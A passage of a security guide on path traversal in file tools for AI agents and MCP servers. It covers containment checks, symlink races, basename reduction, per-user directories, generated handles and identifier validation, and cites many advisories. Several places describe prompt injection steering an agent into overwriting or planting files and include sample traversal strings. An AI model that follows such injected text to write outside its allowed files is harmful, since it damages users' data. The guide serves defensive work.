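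The first branch handles anything that already exists, including a symbolic link whose target is missing. Suppose `draft` is a link in Alice's directory that points to `/srv/notes/bob/draft`, and Bob has no file of that name. A simple test for existence follows the link and reports that `draft` doesn't exist. A handler that then checks only the parent accepts the name as a new file in Alice's directory. But when it writes the note, the operating system follows the link and creates the file in Bob's directory. The pseudocode therefore looks for the directory entry without following the link. `resolve` then fails because there is no target, and the call ends. In Python, `os.path.lexists()` performs the first step and `resolve(strict=True)` performs the second.

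For a new file, the code resolves the parent directory and adds the last part of the path. It rejects `..` as the last part, because adding it to the resolved parent would lead up a level while the text of the path still appeared to be inside the allowed directory. The parent must already exist. A tool that should also create missing directories can create them one level at a time and check each level, or start from the closest existing directory.

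Python's `resolve()` can do much of this. In its default, non-strict mode, it follows the links that exist and appends the rest of the path, so a Python handler needs only one call to `resolve()` and one to `is_relative_to()`. Node.js's `realpath` has no such mode, so the Filesystem server needed a separate branch for new files.

The check accepts the allowed directory itself, since `real` and `base` are then identical. This is correct for listing files, but a tool that can delete or move directories should explicitly refuse to do so to the allowed directory.

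A short set of tests can detect the errors described so far. Each test uses a directory that the developer sets up with the necessary files and links:

| Name | What the developer sets up | Correct result | Error that the test detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shopping` | An ordinary note | Accept | A check that refuses everything |
| `new-list` | Nothing | Accept | No support for new files |
| `../alice2/todo` | A note in a neighboring directory | Refuse | Comparing characters |
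| `team` | A link to a file outside | Refuse | Ignoring links, or catching the refusal |
| `today` | A link to `monday` in the same directory | Accept and return the path of `monday` | Returning the unresolved path |
| `draft` | A link to a missing file outside | Refuse | Treating a broken link as a new file |

Developers should keep such tests and run them on every new version. On October 28, 2026, the Model Context Protocol project published an advisory for its Git server, described later in this section. A sibling advisory covered the Filesystem server. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) calls the Filesystem server's flaw a regression, meaning that a later change broke something that had worked. That server had received its fixes for the prefix and link errors more than a year earlier.

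The comparison must also follow the file system's rules for which names are equal. The usual file system on macOS treats `ss` and `ß` as the same in file names, but many programs don't. In Cybernews' *Hackers can overwrite sensitive files on macOS using a filename trick*, researchers at CERT/CC, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, describe how attackers can exploit this. A tool that refuses to overwrite `passwd` may accept `paßwd` and overwrite the same file. The affected software included Deno, a program for running JavaScript, whose file access restrictions failed on alternative spellings.

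Different spellings of the same path are mainly a problem for lists of forbidden files. A containment check that wrongly treats two spellings of Alice's directory as different will refuse a legitimate note, which is annoying but safe. The same mistake in a rule against opening a particular file lets the file through. An agent tool runs this risk if it allows access to a whole project but tries to exclude the file with the passwords. Moving that file out of the allowed directory is more reliable than predicting every spelling of its name.

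### Why a race remains

Opening the checked path removes the race in the Python SDK but leaves another. Suppose the handler checks `/srv/notes/alice/recipes/soup` while `recipes` is an ordinary directory. Before the handler opens the file, another process renames `recipes` and puts a link to Bob's recipes in its place. The handler then opens the path it checked, but the operating system resolves that path again from the root, follows the new link and opens Bob's `soup` file.

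This happens because the operating system resolves the path again each time it is used. Resolving the path a second time before using it shortens the gap, but the process can still make its change after the second check. The `O_NOFOLLOW` option tells the operating system not to follow links, but it applies only to the last component of the path, and here the link is in the middle.

AgentKit Works' *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026) lists a gap of this kind, a "parent-directory-swap", as still open in the Filesystem server on Windows in November 2026. AgentKit Works sells add-ons for agents, and its account is weak evidence because it describes the problem first as a swap and later as a specially written path, which would be a different fault. The same list includes names such as `file.txt:stream`, which Windows uses for extra data attached to a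 file. Such names would pass checks on a file's name or type, although the data is in the same directory. The company advises against relying on the server's path validation as a hard boundary on Windows, which is sensible if even one of these reports is right.

A handler that only reads can open the file before checking it. It then uses the operating system to identify the file it opened, and returns the contents only if that file is inside the directory. Otherwise it closes the file without using it, and nothing leaks. This works less well for writing, because opening a file can create it or erase its contents before the check.

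The more general solution is to open files relative to a directory handle, the reference a program receives when it opens a directory. The handle keeps referring to that directory even if someone renames the directory or puts a link at its old path. The notes server can open `/srv/notes/alice` at startup and keep the handle. To reach `recipes/soup`, it opens `recipes` relative to that handle, without following links, and then opens `soup` relative to the second handle it receives. If another process replaces `recipes` between the two steps, the second handle still refers to the original directory.

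To keep a path inside a directory, the program or the operating system must restrict how each component of the path is resolved, as well as where resolution starts. The Unix function `openat` opens a path relative to a directory handle, but it follows `..` and symbolic links out of the directory, and it ignores the handle if the path is absolute. Python's `dir_fd` parameter has the same limits.

Linux can check a path and open the file in a single operation. Since kernel version 5.6, released in 2020, the call `openat2` accepts the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. With this flag, the kernel follows the path and returns an error as soon as a component would lead above the starting directory. It also rejects absolute paths. If the call succeeds, it returns a handle for the open file, so no separate check can go out of date. If someone moves directories at the same time and the kernel can't verify that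 a `..` stayed inside, it returns an error that means the program should try again.

The flag rejects every absolute symbolic link, even one that points back into the allowed directory, so it breaks some harmless setups. It also lets a path cross mount points, where an administrator has attached another file system or made a different directory appear inside this one. A separate flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, blocks this. The call only opens files. To delete or rename one safely, a program has to open the parent directory this way and then pass the last part of the name to a different function. The call exists only on Linux, so a server that also runs on Windows and macOS needs something else there.

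Go's standard library has offered a more portable version since February 2025. A program calls `os.OpenRoot("/srv/notes/alice")` and receives an `os.Root`, whose functions for opening, creating and deleting files refuse any name that leads outside:

```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/srv/notes/alice")
// handle err
file, err := root.Open("recipes/soup")    // opens the note
file, err = root.Open("../bob/todo")      // returns an error
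```

Unlike the component in File Browser, `os.Root` checks links as it follows the path. It allows links that stay inside the directory, provided they are relative. It doesn't block mount points or device files, and the race remains when a Go program runs as JavaScript. The functions can also have bugs. Until Go 1.24.3, the name `../` opened the parent directory, although not the files in it. That hole was much smaller than the ones above, but it would have let a listing tool show the names of all the users on the notes server.

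Rust programmers can use the cap-std library. Its `Dir` type represents an open directory, and a function that receives a `Dir` can use it to open files inside that directory but not outside it. The library uses `openat2` on Linux where it can and otherwise follows the path step by step. This is close to the capabilities Hardy asked for. The compiler at Tymshare could not have overwritten the billing file through a handle for the user's directory.

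The protection covers only code that uses the `Dir`. Other code in the same program can still call Rust's ordinary file functions with any path, so if a developer forgets one handler, it stays unprotected. Containing hostile Rust code requires a sandbox around the whole process, and the library isn't meant for that.

None of these methods detects a hard link, which is a second name for an existing file. If someone has given Bob's list a second name in Alice's directory, there is no symbolic link to follow and no outside path to find, because the file is in both directories. Only controlling who may create files in the allowed directory helps against this.

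The pseudocode is probably enough for a notes server on one person's laptop, as long as no untrusted process can write to the directory. A handle is worth the extra work when several users share the server or when the agent can run code as well as use its file tools. In Go, `os.Root` takes hardly any extra work, so there is little reason to use anything else in a new server.

### When the program follows a pointer of its own

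To fix the missing `repo_path` check of 2025, the Git server resolved the path in each call and compared it with the configured repository. The server's advisory of October 2026 involves a path that was inside the allowed directory, where a small text file could be used to get around this check.

In most repositories, `.git` is a directory that holds the recorded history. It can also be a one-line file that gives the location of that directory. Git creates such files itself, for example when one repository contains another. Suppose Alice has started the server for `/home/alice/recipes`, and the subdirectory `old` contains a `.git` file that points to her diary's repository. A call with the path `/home/alice/recipes/old` passes the containment check. Git then reads the `.git` file and works on the diary's repository.

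The operating system treats this `.git` as an ordinary text file, so `resolve` has no link to follow and correctly reports a path inside `recipes`. A directory handle wouldn't help either, because Git reads the line and opens the second location itself. According to rulestack, tool calls could read and change a repository outside the boundary. Version 2026.10.28 fixes the fault.

A handler can guard against this by checking the location that Git arrives at as well as the one it starts from. The command `git rev-parse --absolute-git-dir` prints where the history is stored, and the handler can apply the same containment check to that path. Repositories nested in the usual way still work, since Git keeps their history inside the outer repository. Git also lets people attach a second working directory to a repository stored elsewhere, and the check would refuse that directory. Alice could explicitly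 allow the other location if she needs it.

This doesn't cover every pointer in Git. A setting can place the working files in a different directory from the history, and another file can tell Git to look for stored data in a second repository. One of the flaws that the Git project fixed in November involved another pointer, `HEAD`, a small file that names the current branch. Git keeps each branch in its own file. When someone copied an empty repository, Git accepted the branch name that the remote server supplied for `HEAD` without validating it. Help Net Security explains that a malicious server could put traversal components in the name, so that a later update to the branch wrote outside the intended directory.

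A file that passes the path check can still cause a program to open files outside the directory. Many configuration files can include another file by path, and a document can load an image from elsewhere on the disk. If a tool passes a checked path to a program that follows such references, the tool's developer has to find out which other files the program will open. If that list is long or changes with each version, restricting which files the program can access is more practical than checking each reference.

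Whether users have the fix for the Git server also depends on which version they run. The project's instructions use `uvx`, a command that downloads and runs Python programs, to start the server, and rulestack points out that they don't specify a version. `uvx` can reuse a copy it downloaded earlier, so someone who set up the server in the summer may still have the old check. Writing `mcp-server-git@2026.10.28` in the configuration selects that version, but the user then has to change the number by hand when the next fix comes out.

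## Keeping only the last part of a name, and giving each user a separate directory

A containment check accepts any path that ends inside the allowed directory, including paths through subdirectories. Many tools don't need that flexibility. If all of Alice's notes are in one directory, the handler can choose the directory and keep only the last component of the supplied name, called the basename. This defense is called basename reduction.

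### What is left of the name

Python's `os.path.basename()` returns whatever follows the last slash:

```python
from os.path import basename

basename("shopping")               # shopping
basename("recipes/soup")           # soup
basename("/srv/notes/bob/todo")    # todo
basename("../bob/todo")            # todo
basename("recipes/")               # empty string
```

One short function call reduces both the absolute path and the path with `..` to `todo`, which the handler then looks for in Alice's directory. This stops the two most common forms of path traversal.

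The result for a trailing slash depends on the function. Python's documentation warns that its `basename()` returns an empty string where the Unix program of the same name returns the last directory. PHP's function behaves like the Unix program, which *basename("/path/directory/") returns directory* (mborchert71, 2014) reports as a fault. Given `recipes/`, Python's newer pathlib module also returns `recipes`. The forum post *Clarify if os.path.basename is equivalent to pathlib.Path.name* points out that a table in the documentation nevertheless lists pathlib's `name` attribute as equivalent to `basename()`. If a developer switches a handler that refuses empty names from `basename()` to pathlib, the handler will stop rejecting `recipes/` and treat it as a note called `recipes`.

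### Names that need another check

The table uses Python's `os.path.basename()` on Linux, except where a row mentions another system.

| Case | Supplied name | Result | Is the reduction enough? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent directory | `..` | `..` | No | Refuse `.` and `..` |
| Nothing left | `recipes/` | Empty | No | Refuse an empty name |
| Backslashes | `..\bob\todo` | Unchanged | Only while the file stays on Linux | Refuse backslashes on every system |
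| Leading hyphen | `-5` | Unchanged | Yes, unless a command receives the name | Refuse it, or protect the command |
| Hidden file | `.git` | Unchanged | No, if other programs use the directory | Refuse a leading dot |
| Windows device | `NUL.txt` | Unchanged | No | Refuse reserved names |
| Over-long name | 300 letters | Unchanged | Yes, the system refuses it | Check the length and return a clear error |
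| Letter case | `Todo`, when `todo` exists | Unchanged | Not on the usual macOS and Windows file systems | Create a file only if none exists |
| Unicode form | `café`, typed in two ways | Unchanged | No | Convert names to one form |
| Symbolic link | `team` | Unchanged | No | Keep the containment check |

An empty name is dangerous because joining it to Alice's directory gives the directory itself. A tool that reads notes would only fail, but one that deletes could remove everything in it. Some attachment tools do delete whole directories, such as the cleanup tool in mail-mcp-bridge, which VulDB's *fatbobman mail-mcp-bridge d9e7d9acc2abcf9da8252d76506fc5afbc08d08e Path Traversal* describes.

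Keeping only the last part of a name does not block hidden files, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold settings. The `.git` file that redirected the Git server to another repository is a hidden file, and so are most of the startup files that a shell runs. A notes server can refuse all names that begin with a dot without losing any features. A coding agent has to edit such files, so its developer would need a list of particular names to protect.

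Windows reserves names such as `CON`, `NUL` and `COM1` for devices. Barré, in *Reserved filenames on Windows (CON, PRN, AUX, NUL...)*, traces them to DOS, where `PRN` was the printer and `NUL` discarded all input. A tool that saves a note as `NUL` might therefore report success and store nothing. According to Microsoft's *Naming Files, Paths, and Namespaces*, adding an extension doesn't help, because `NUL.txt` and `NUL.tar.gz` are equivalent to `NUL`. The page also advises against names that end in a space or a period.

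A complete check for device names is hard to write. Werkzeug is a Python library for web applications, and its *Utilities* page documents `safe_join()`, a function that joins an untrusted path to a trusted directory. On Windows, a path ending in a device name made the program open the device and wait forever for data. GitLab lists this fault as fixed in version 3.1.4. GCVE's *Improper Handling of Windows Device Names* records three more fixes in 2026. The January fix covered names with an extension or trailing spaces, the February fix covered names that follow another component, as in `example/NUL`, and the September fix covered names with a colon, as in `NUL:`. Reducing the path to its last component before the check would have prevented only the February case.

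The three records from 2026 each have a severity score of 6.3, because the program hangs but leaks nothing. Developers can avoid maintaining their own list of reserved names by calling `os.path.isreserved()`, which Python added in version 3.13. The function exists only on Windows and, according to the documentation, is an approximation because the rules change between Windows releases.

To handle letter case, a developer might lowercase both names before comparing them. Python's `normcase()` does this on Windows but returns the name unchanged on macOS, where `Todo` and `todo` are usually the same file too. Unicode causes a similar problem because the "é" in `café` can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. On Linux these are two different file names, so a request from Alice's model to read `café` can fail with an error that the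 note doesn't exist, even though `café` appears in the list of notes. Python's `unicodedata.normalize()` converts both spellings to one, and the handler should call it both when saving and when reading.

A name's length in bytes also depends on the encoding. Most Linux file systems allow 255 bytes for a name, and a Chinese character usually takes three, so a name of 100 Chinese characters can be too long.

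### Functions that clean file names

Several libraries offer a function that turns any string into a usable file name, such as Werkzeug's `secure_filename()`. It keeps the directories as part of the name, so `../../../etc/passwd` becomes `etc_passwd`. It also removes accents and other characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. The version 2.2 code, copied in the forum thread *flask file handling werkzeug vs flask uploads* (Harrison, 2014), also strips dots and underscores from both ends of the name but sets no maximum length.

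Agent developers write such functions too. One in CAMEL-AI, a framework for building agents, replaces slashes, colons and dots with underscores, cuts the result to a maximum length and uses a default name if nothing is left (*Source code for camel.utils.filename*). A simpler function in Kibitzr, a program that monitors web pages for changes, deletes everything except letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots.

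Working through the code of each function by hand gives these results on Linux. The Chinese characters in the fifth row mean "grocery shopping".

| Supplied name | `basename` | `secure_filename` | CAMEL-AI | Kibitzr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../bob/todo` | `todo` | `bob_todo` | `bob_todo` | `..bobtodo` |
| `..` | `..` | Empty | The default name | `..` |
| `.profile` | `.profile` | `profile` | `profile` | `.profile` |
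| `-5` | `-5` | `-5` | `-5` | `-5` |
| `买菜.txt` | `买菜.txt` | `txt` | `txt` | `买菜.txt` |
| `soup.txt` | `soup.txt` | `soup.txt` | `soup_txt` | `soup.txt` |

None of them removes the leading hyphen. Kibitzr's function also leaves `..` intact, so a developer who copied it into a file tool would still need a separate check for it. According to a comment in CAMEL-AI's code, `my/file:name*.txt` becomes `my_file_name.txt`, but the pattern below it also replaces the dot, so the result is `my_file_name_txt`. This doesn't harm security, but a program that identifies files by their extension would no longer recognize the file.

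The fifth row matters more in practice because it affects honest users. The manual for Quart-Uploads, a library that relies on `secure_filename()`, warns in *Non-ASCII Filename Support* that a name written entirely in Chinese or Japanese can lose everything but its extension. It advises developers to choose the name themselves or generate a random one. Otherwise, every photo with a Chinese name would get the same file name.

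Both `secure_filename()` and CAMEL-AI's function check for device names only when they run on Windows. Neither check protects a Linux server that stores files for Windows users, for example in a folder that syncs to their laptops.

### Two notes called todo

The main cost of basename reduction is that it removes subdirectories. Suppose Alice keeps one list for work and another for the garden, and her model saves both:

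```python
save_note("work/todo", "Call the accountant")    # writes /srv/notes/alice/todo
save_note("garden/todo", "Plant the beans")      # overwrites the same file
read_note("work/todo")                           # returns "Plant the beans"
```

All three calls succeed. Each path stays inside Alice's directory, so the containment check accepts them, and nothing indicates to the model that the work list shouldn't be about beans. The accountant's reminder is gone. An attacker can cause the same loss on purpose with a web page that steers the agent into saving a summary of the page as `summaries/shopping`, which destroys Alice's shopping list without any `..` in the name.

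With `secure_filename()`, the two lists would have become `work_todo` and `garden_todo`. But `work/todo` and `work todo` would still collide, as would `résumé` and `resume`. Werkzeug leaves the caller to ensure that names are unique and to handle an empty result.

The operating system can prevent the overwriting. In Python, `open(path, "x")` creates a file and fails if one already exists. The check and the creation are a single operation, so another process can't create the file between them, as it could with a separate check. The file system also applies its own rules about which names are equal, so the handler doesn't need to account for letter case or Unicode. `save_note` can use this mode by default, with a separate tool for editing existing notes. This mode doesn't protect reads, so `read_note("work/todo")` would still return the wrong list if the handler kept only the last part of the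 name.

Some programs need subdirectories. An Apache commit message, *security(file_svc): containment check on save_file to block agent-contact path traversal*, explains why the developers rejected a rule that every file name must be a basename. (The "agents" there are remote programs, not language models.) Some callers of the save function passed a directory and a name, but others passed an empty directory and a relative path assembled from cleaned identifiers. The rule would have broken the second group. The developers instead resolved the final path and checked its location, which worked for both kinds of caller.

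### Refusing a name or changing it

The collision happened because the handler changed the name without reporting it. It could have refused any name that wasn't already a single component:

```python
def plain_name(name):
    if name in ("", ".", "..") or "/" in name or "\\" in name:
        refuse("Note names cannot contain slashes. Try 'work-todo'.")
    if name.startswith((".", "-")):
        refuse("Note names must not start with a dot or a hyphen.")
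    return name
```

The model receives the message as the result of its call and can try `work-todo`. Alice's two lists then have different names, and both are in the model's context. The message should include the rule and a suggested valid name, but not the server's full path, which would only help an attacker.

Lethean's *fix(agentci): split path sanitising and validation* takes this approach in Go. Its function returns an error for an empty string and for a forward slash or backslash. The same file's pattern of permitted characters allows dots and hyphens, so anyone who copies only the pattern has to exclude `..` separately.

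Each refused call requires another round with the model, and a weak model may repeat the same mistake several times. Refusal also works badly when the model didn't choose the name. Suppose a colleague sends Alice an attachment called `Q3/Q4 budget.pdf`. The agent can't correct a name that the sender wrote, and Alice still wants her file. In that case the tool has to change the name, but it can report the change to the model by returning both the original name and the new one.

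A tool should reject names that the model can easily replace, and change names that come with someone else's data. A tool that changes a name without reporting the change has the drawbacks of both approaches.

### Tools that accept the directory from the model

In most public advisories about agent tools that save files, the handler lets the model choose the directory as well as the file name, which is a simpler fault than any in the tables above.

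MCP Atlassian connects agents to Confluence, a company wiki, and Jira, a task tracker. Before version 0.17.0, its tool for downloading attachments wrote to any path given in the `download_path` parameter, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27825 Detail*. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-408* (2026) quotes the parameter's description, "Full path where the file should be saved", which included `/tmp/image.png` as an example. A model that followed this description exactly would write outside any directory the administrator intended. The handler turned relative paths into absolute ones but never compared them with an allowed directory, because the server had no setting for one. A second tool, which downloaded all of a page's attachments, also lacked this check.

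The advisory's severity score is 9.0. Anyone who could upload an attachment controlled the file's contents, and a prompt injection in a wiki page could supply its location. Together these were enough to plant a file that the system would later run.

In mcp-google-workspace, the tool that saved Gmail attachments called a helper named `validateSavePath`. The helper resolved the path but didn't require it to be in any particular directory, according to *j3k0 mcp-google-workspace 1.0.0 Arbitrary File Write* (ccccccctfi, 2026). A reviewer who saw only the call could easily have assumed that the path was safe. The flaw received a CVE number in June (CIRCL, *CVE-2026-10277 (GCVE-0-2026-10277)*, 2026).

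Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building agents, had a similar fault in a plugin for its .NET version. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* lists 1.71.0 as the fixed version. Developers who can't upgrade can add a filter that checks each call to the plugin's download and upload functions and allows only listed local paths. This works because the framework runs the filter after the model has written the arguments and before the function receives them.

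Agno, another agent framework, did have a base directory for its Python tools. A January message on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) shows that the code joined the model's file name to that directory and never checked the result. The tools could therefore read, write and run files outside the directory. The message describes names with `../`, but an absolute path would have worked too. OSV's *CVE-2026-76832* (2026) followed in August with a severity score of 8.5.

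Keeping only the last part of the name would have stopped the traversal in Agno, but it would also have ruled out subdirectories. The attachment tools would first have needed a design change, because someone other than the model has to decide where downloads go. The simplest change is to set one downloads directory in the server's configuration. Alice can move a file afterwards if she wants it elsewhere.

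### Taking the directory from the login

On a server with several users, one fixed directory isn't enough. Namespacing gives each user, session or project a separate one, and the program chooses it:

```python
def save_note(name, text, login):      # the server fills in login
    folder = NOTES / login.user_id
    path = checked_path(folder, plain_name(name))
    write_new(path, text)
```

The schema given to the model lists only `name` and `text`. The server gets `login` from the credentials sent with the request, which the model doesn't write. When Bob's agent sends the name `todo`, it therefore always reaches Bob's own list. The user ID should be an internal number, because a name that users choose could be `..` or differ from another user's only in letter case.

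A developer can undo all of this by adding one parameter:

```python
def save_note(user, name, text):       # the model fills in all three
    folder = NOTES / user
    path = checked_path(folder, plain_name(name))
    write_new(path, text)
```

If Bob's agent sends `alice` as the user and `diary` as the name, `plain_name` accepts the name. The containment check also passes, because it compares the path with Alice's directory. Both checks work correctly, but the caller has chosen which directory is allowed. Even without an attacker, a model might reasonably put `bob` in the `user` field when Alice says "make a note for Bob to buy milk".

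Werkzeug gives the same warning about its function for sending files from a directory. The path may come from the client, but the directory "must not be a value provided by the client". The download tools in AIPex, an agent that works in a web browser, accepted both a folder and a file name from the model. A change proposed by sebastiondev would clean both. Cleaning a folder name can keep a download out of the wrong place on one person's computer, but it can't determine which user the folder belongs to.

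A server can give each user a separate directory only if it can identify the user. According to OSV, MCP Atlassian's web endpoints had no authentication by default, and a request without credentials could use the server's own Confluence account. Without a login, such a server has no user identity from which to derive a directory. Its operator would have to require users to log in, or run a separate copy of the server for each person.

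If a server gives each conversation its own directory and the model selects the directory with a handle, the server still has to use the login to check that the handle belongs to Alice.

Separate directories for users do little against prompt injection. When a web page steers Alice's agent, the agent's tool calls use her login and can reach all of her notes. A separate directory for each task limits the damage, since an agent summarizing a web page can then overwrite only the files of that task. But Alice has to copy anything she wants to keep, or give the next task access to it.

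The server must also keep users separate in anything else it stores by note name. If it caches recently read notes by name alone, Bob may request `todo` and receive Alice's list, even though their files are in different directories. Including the user ID in the cache key prevents this.

### File names that the program generates

A server can avoid most of these problems by never using the model's text as a file name. When Alice's model saves a note, the server generates a name for the file, keeps the model's name as a label and returns a short handle. It records all of them in a table:

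| Handle | Owner | Label | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n41` | Alice | `work/todo` | `/srv/notes/alice/8c1f20` |
| `n42` | Alice | `garden/todo` | `/srv/notes/alice/e07b93` |
| `n43` | Bob | `todo` | `/srv/notes/bob/51da6c` |

To read a note, the model sends its handle, `n41`. The server looks for a row with that handle and Alice as the owner, and opens the file listed there. If there is no such row, the call fails. The label is only text in a table, so it can contain slashes, Chinese characters or even `../bob/todo` without affecting which file the server opens. Alice's notes can also appear to be in subdirectories again, and two notes can share a label without overwriting each other.

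The owner column is essential because handles like these are easy to guess. Long random handles are harder to guess, but a model has to copy them exactly and they take up more of its context. With short handles, a model that writes `n42` instead of `n41` opens the wrong note. The server can make the mistake visible by returning the note's label along with its text.

A Gmail attachment tool listed by Socket, a company that checks software packages, returns the path where it stored each download and, in a separate field, the original file name. It also accepts an optional destination directory as an argument, so it still needs a containment check.

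Handles also help with uploads, because the caller can send a file's content first, receive a handle for it, and give the upload tool that handle instead of a path. MCP Atlassian's upload tools took a `file_path` that callers expected to refer to their own computer. When the server ran on another machine, it opened that path on its own disk and attached the file it found there, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wm45-qh3g-v83f* (2026). The tools couldn't accept the file's content instead. Reducing the path to a basename wouldn't have helped, because the server would still have looked on the wrong machine.

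Generated names have drawbacks. Alice can't find her work list by browsing the directory, and a backup without the table contains only files with names like `8c1f20`. The server also has to update the table and the files together. A coding agent can't use generated names because compilers and other programs expect particular file names.

The label is still untrusted text. If the developer later adds an export function that writes each note to a file named after its label, `../bob/todo` becomes a path again, and that function needs checks that the rest of the server doesn't. An extension copied from a supplied name is also untrusted, and many systems use the extension to decide which program opens a file. A server that generates names but keeps the supplied extension should therefore accept only the few types it expects.

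## Identifiers used as file names, and how to validate them

A notes server that looks up the identifier `n41` in a table can keep it out of the file path. Many servers instead name each file after its identifier, so session 4127 is stored in `sessions/4127`. These identifiers carry the same risks as any other file name.

Developers often miss the risk of path traversal through an identifier because the parameter doesn't look like a path. Someone who adds a containment check for `file_path` may not think to add one for `session_id`. In ordinary use the values are all short numbers or codes, so nothing fails in testing. The schema usually declares identifiers as strings, which can also hold a path such as `../bob/todo`. Strings are used partly because many identifiers contain letters and partly because JavaScript can round long numbers. It rounds 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, for example,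 which could identify somebody else's record.

### A project number inside a web address

Sun and colleagues used their VIPER-MCP system to find a clear case in lanhu-mcp, a server that had about 1,700 stars on GitHub. Its `lanhu_say` tool, which manages a project's messages, takes a web address declared as a string named `url`. The handler extracts the project's number from the address's `pid` parameter. The developer expected a number, but the handler joined whatever text it found to a file path without checking it.

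A handler with the same fault could look like this:

```python
def project_messages(url):
    pid = parse_qs(urlparse(url).query)["pid"][0]
    return open("/srv/messages/" + pid).read()
```

For `https://design.example/project?pid=4127`, it opens `/srv/messages/4127`. If `pid` is `../notes/bob/todo`, it opens Bob's list.

A stricter type in the schema wouldn't have helped much, because the schema describes `url`, and a URL with dots and slashes in one of its parameters is still valid. Many frameworks convert a tool's arguments to the declared types, but they don't convert `pid`, because the handler extracts it afterwards.

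The fault was also hard to see at first, because when the researchers tried to pass a value that wasn't a number, the model replaced it with one before calling the tool. When they later got the value through unchanged, the tool returned the contents of a file outside its directory. A developer who tests the tool only by chatting with an agent might never see it fail, so it is better to call the handler directly with bad values. The CVE number for this fault was still pending when the paper appeared.

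When an identifier should be a number, the simplest fix is to convert it to one and build the path from the result. Python's `int("../notes/bob/todo")` raises an error, which ends the call. The handler has to use the converted number, not just test that the conversion works. JavaScript's `parseInt("41/../43")` returns 41 and ignores the rest, so code that checks the identifier with `parseInt` but builds the path from the original text still has the slashes in its path.

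### Session, skill and plugin names

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, stored each session's transcript in a file. According to OSV's *GHSA-5xfq-5mr7-426q* (2026), it built the file's path from the session ID without validating the ID. Callers could also supply the path directly through another parameter, `sessionFile`, so checking only the ID would still have allowed paths outside the sessions directory. Version 2026.2.12 rejects IDs that contain path separators or traversal sequences, and it requires transcript files to be inside the sessions directory, whichever parameter is used.

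An attacker had to log in to OpenClaw's gateway first, and by default the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer. The advisory gives the flaw a score of 5.5 under version 3 of the scoring system, while OSV's *CVE-2026-28482* (2026) gives it 7.1. The higher score fits better, because both entries describe writing files as well as reading them, and the lower score is for a flaw that doesn't let the attacker change any files.

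Strands Agents, a library for building agents, had a similar fault. Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting strands-agents package, versions [,1.5.0)* (2025) describes how the library used unchecked session and agent IDs to build paths both on disk and in S3, Amazon's storage service. S3 has no real directories. Each object has a key, a single string that may contain slashes, and two dots in a key may have no special meaning. But if a server stores each session under `sessions/<id>/state`, an ID containing a slash, such as `41/backup`, gives `sessions/41/backup/state`, which lies among the objects of session 41. The server can't resolve a key the way it resolves a path, so it depends much more on validating the ID.

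Some of these faults are minor. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists path traversal through a skill name in skill-vision-control (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19335* (2026)) and through a session ID in claude-sesh (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19327* (2026)). Both attacks need local access and score 1.9 under CVSS version 4. Someone who can already run commands as the user gains little from them, but an agent may also run such a command because a stranger's web page told it to.

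Names of skills and plugins are less trustworthy, because strangers often write them. A skill is a folder of instructions and files that an agent can load for a particular task. Before version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw could copy skills into a sandbox's working directory under the name given in the skill's own metadata. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-28457* (2026) explains that a name with `../` or an absolute path put the files outside that directory. GitLab's *GHSA-p3h2-2j4p-p83g* (2026) describes the same flaw in MCPHub, which used the name in an uploaded package's manifest. These names come from files inside the packages, so a check on the arguments of tool calls would miss them.

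A program can also turn an acceptable-looking name into a bad one. JavaScript package names can include a scope, as in `@example/notes`. OpenClaw's plugin installer removed the scope and used the rest as a directory name. Averlon's *GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw* shows that a name of the form `@example/..` became `..`, so the installer wrote to the parent directory. A check that rejects only the exact name `..` would have to run after the scope is removed. The skill manager skillctl validated the names of forks, its term for separate copies of a skill. However, GitLab found that the validation accepted `.` and `..`, so a rename could overwrite the parent directory.

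### Identifiers in outgoing web requests

Many tools put the identifier into the URL of a request to another server instead of opening a file. This can also cause path traversal.

FastMCP is a Python library for building MCP servers. It can create tools automatically from an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable list of the requests that a web service accepts. Such a list might include `/api/notes/{note_id}/text`, and the library replaces the part in braces with the model's value. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-338* (2026), versions before 3.2.0 inserted the value without encoding it and then called Python's `urljoin()`, which resolves `..` in an address:

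```python
base = "https://backend.example/"

urljoin(base, "api/notes/41/text")
# https://backend.example/api/notes/41/text

urljoin(base, "api/notes/../status?/text")
# https://backend.example/api/status?/text
```

The identifier in the second call is `../status?`. The dots remove `notes` from the path, and the question mark turns the rest of the template into a query, which the other server may ignore.

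The request carries the MCP server's own credentials, which makes the server a confused deputy. Its developer may have offered the model only a few harmless operations, but the value can direct the request to other operations on the same service that the OpenAPI description omits. OSV's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) gives the fault the maximum score of 10.0. The damage depends on what the credentials permit, so it is much smaller if the server logs in with a read-only account.

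The advisory recommends encoding each value with `quote(value, safe="")`, which turns a slash into `%2F` and a question mark into `%3F`. Python's `quote()` never encodes a dot, although the advisory claims that it does. The identifier `..` passes through unchanged, so `api/notes/../text` becomes `api/text`. An attacker can go up only one level, which is far less useful, but the request still goes to the wrong address. Encoding the dots by hand doesn't solve this, since many programs treat `%2e%2e` in an address as two dots. The code that builds the address has to refuse `.` and `..` as identifiers and encode all others.

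Halo Security describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-48776, in the LangGraph Python SDK, a library for communicating with LangGraph's agent servers. The entry classes it as both path traversal and incorrect authorization. Both labels fit, because changing the address can also change whose data the request is for.

### Five steps for checking an identifier

Suppose the notes server gives each note an ID consisting of the letter `n` and up to six digits. Alice owns `n41` and `n42`, and Bob owns `n43`. A handler can check an ID like this:

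```python
NOTE_ID = re.compile(r"n[0-9]{1,6}")

def find_note(value, login):
    # step 1: the JSON parser has already decoded the value
    if not isinstance(value, str) or len(value) > 7:        # step 2
        refuse("A note ID is a short string such as n41.")
    if not NOTE_ID.fullmatch(value):                        # step 3
        refuse("A note ID is the letter n and up to six digits.")
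    note = notes.get(value)                                 # step 4
    if note is None or note.owner != login.user_id:         # step 5
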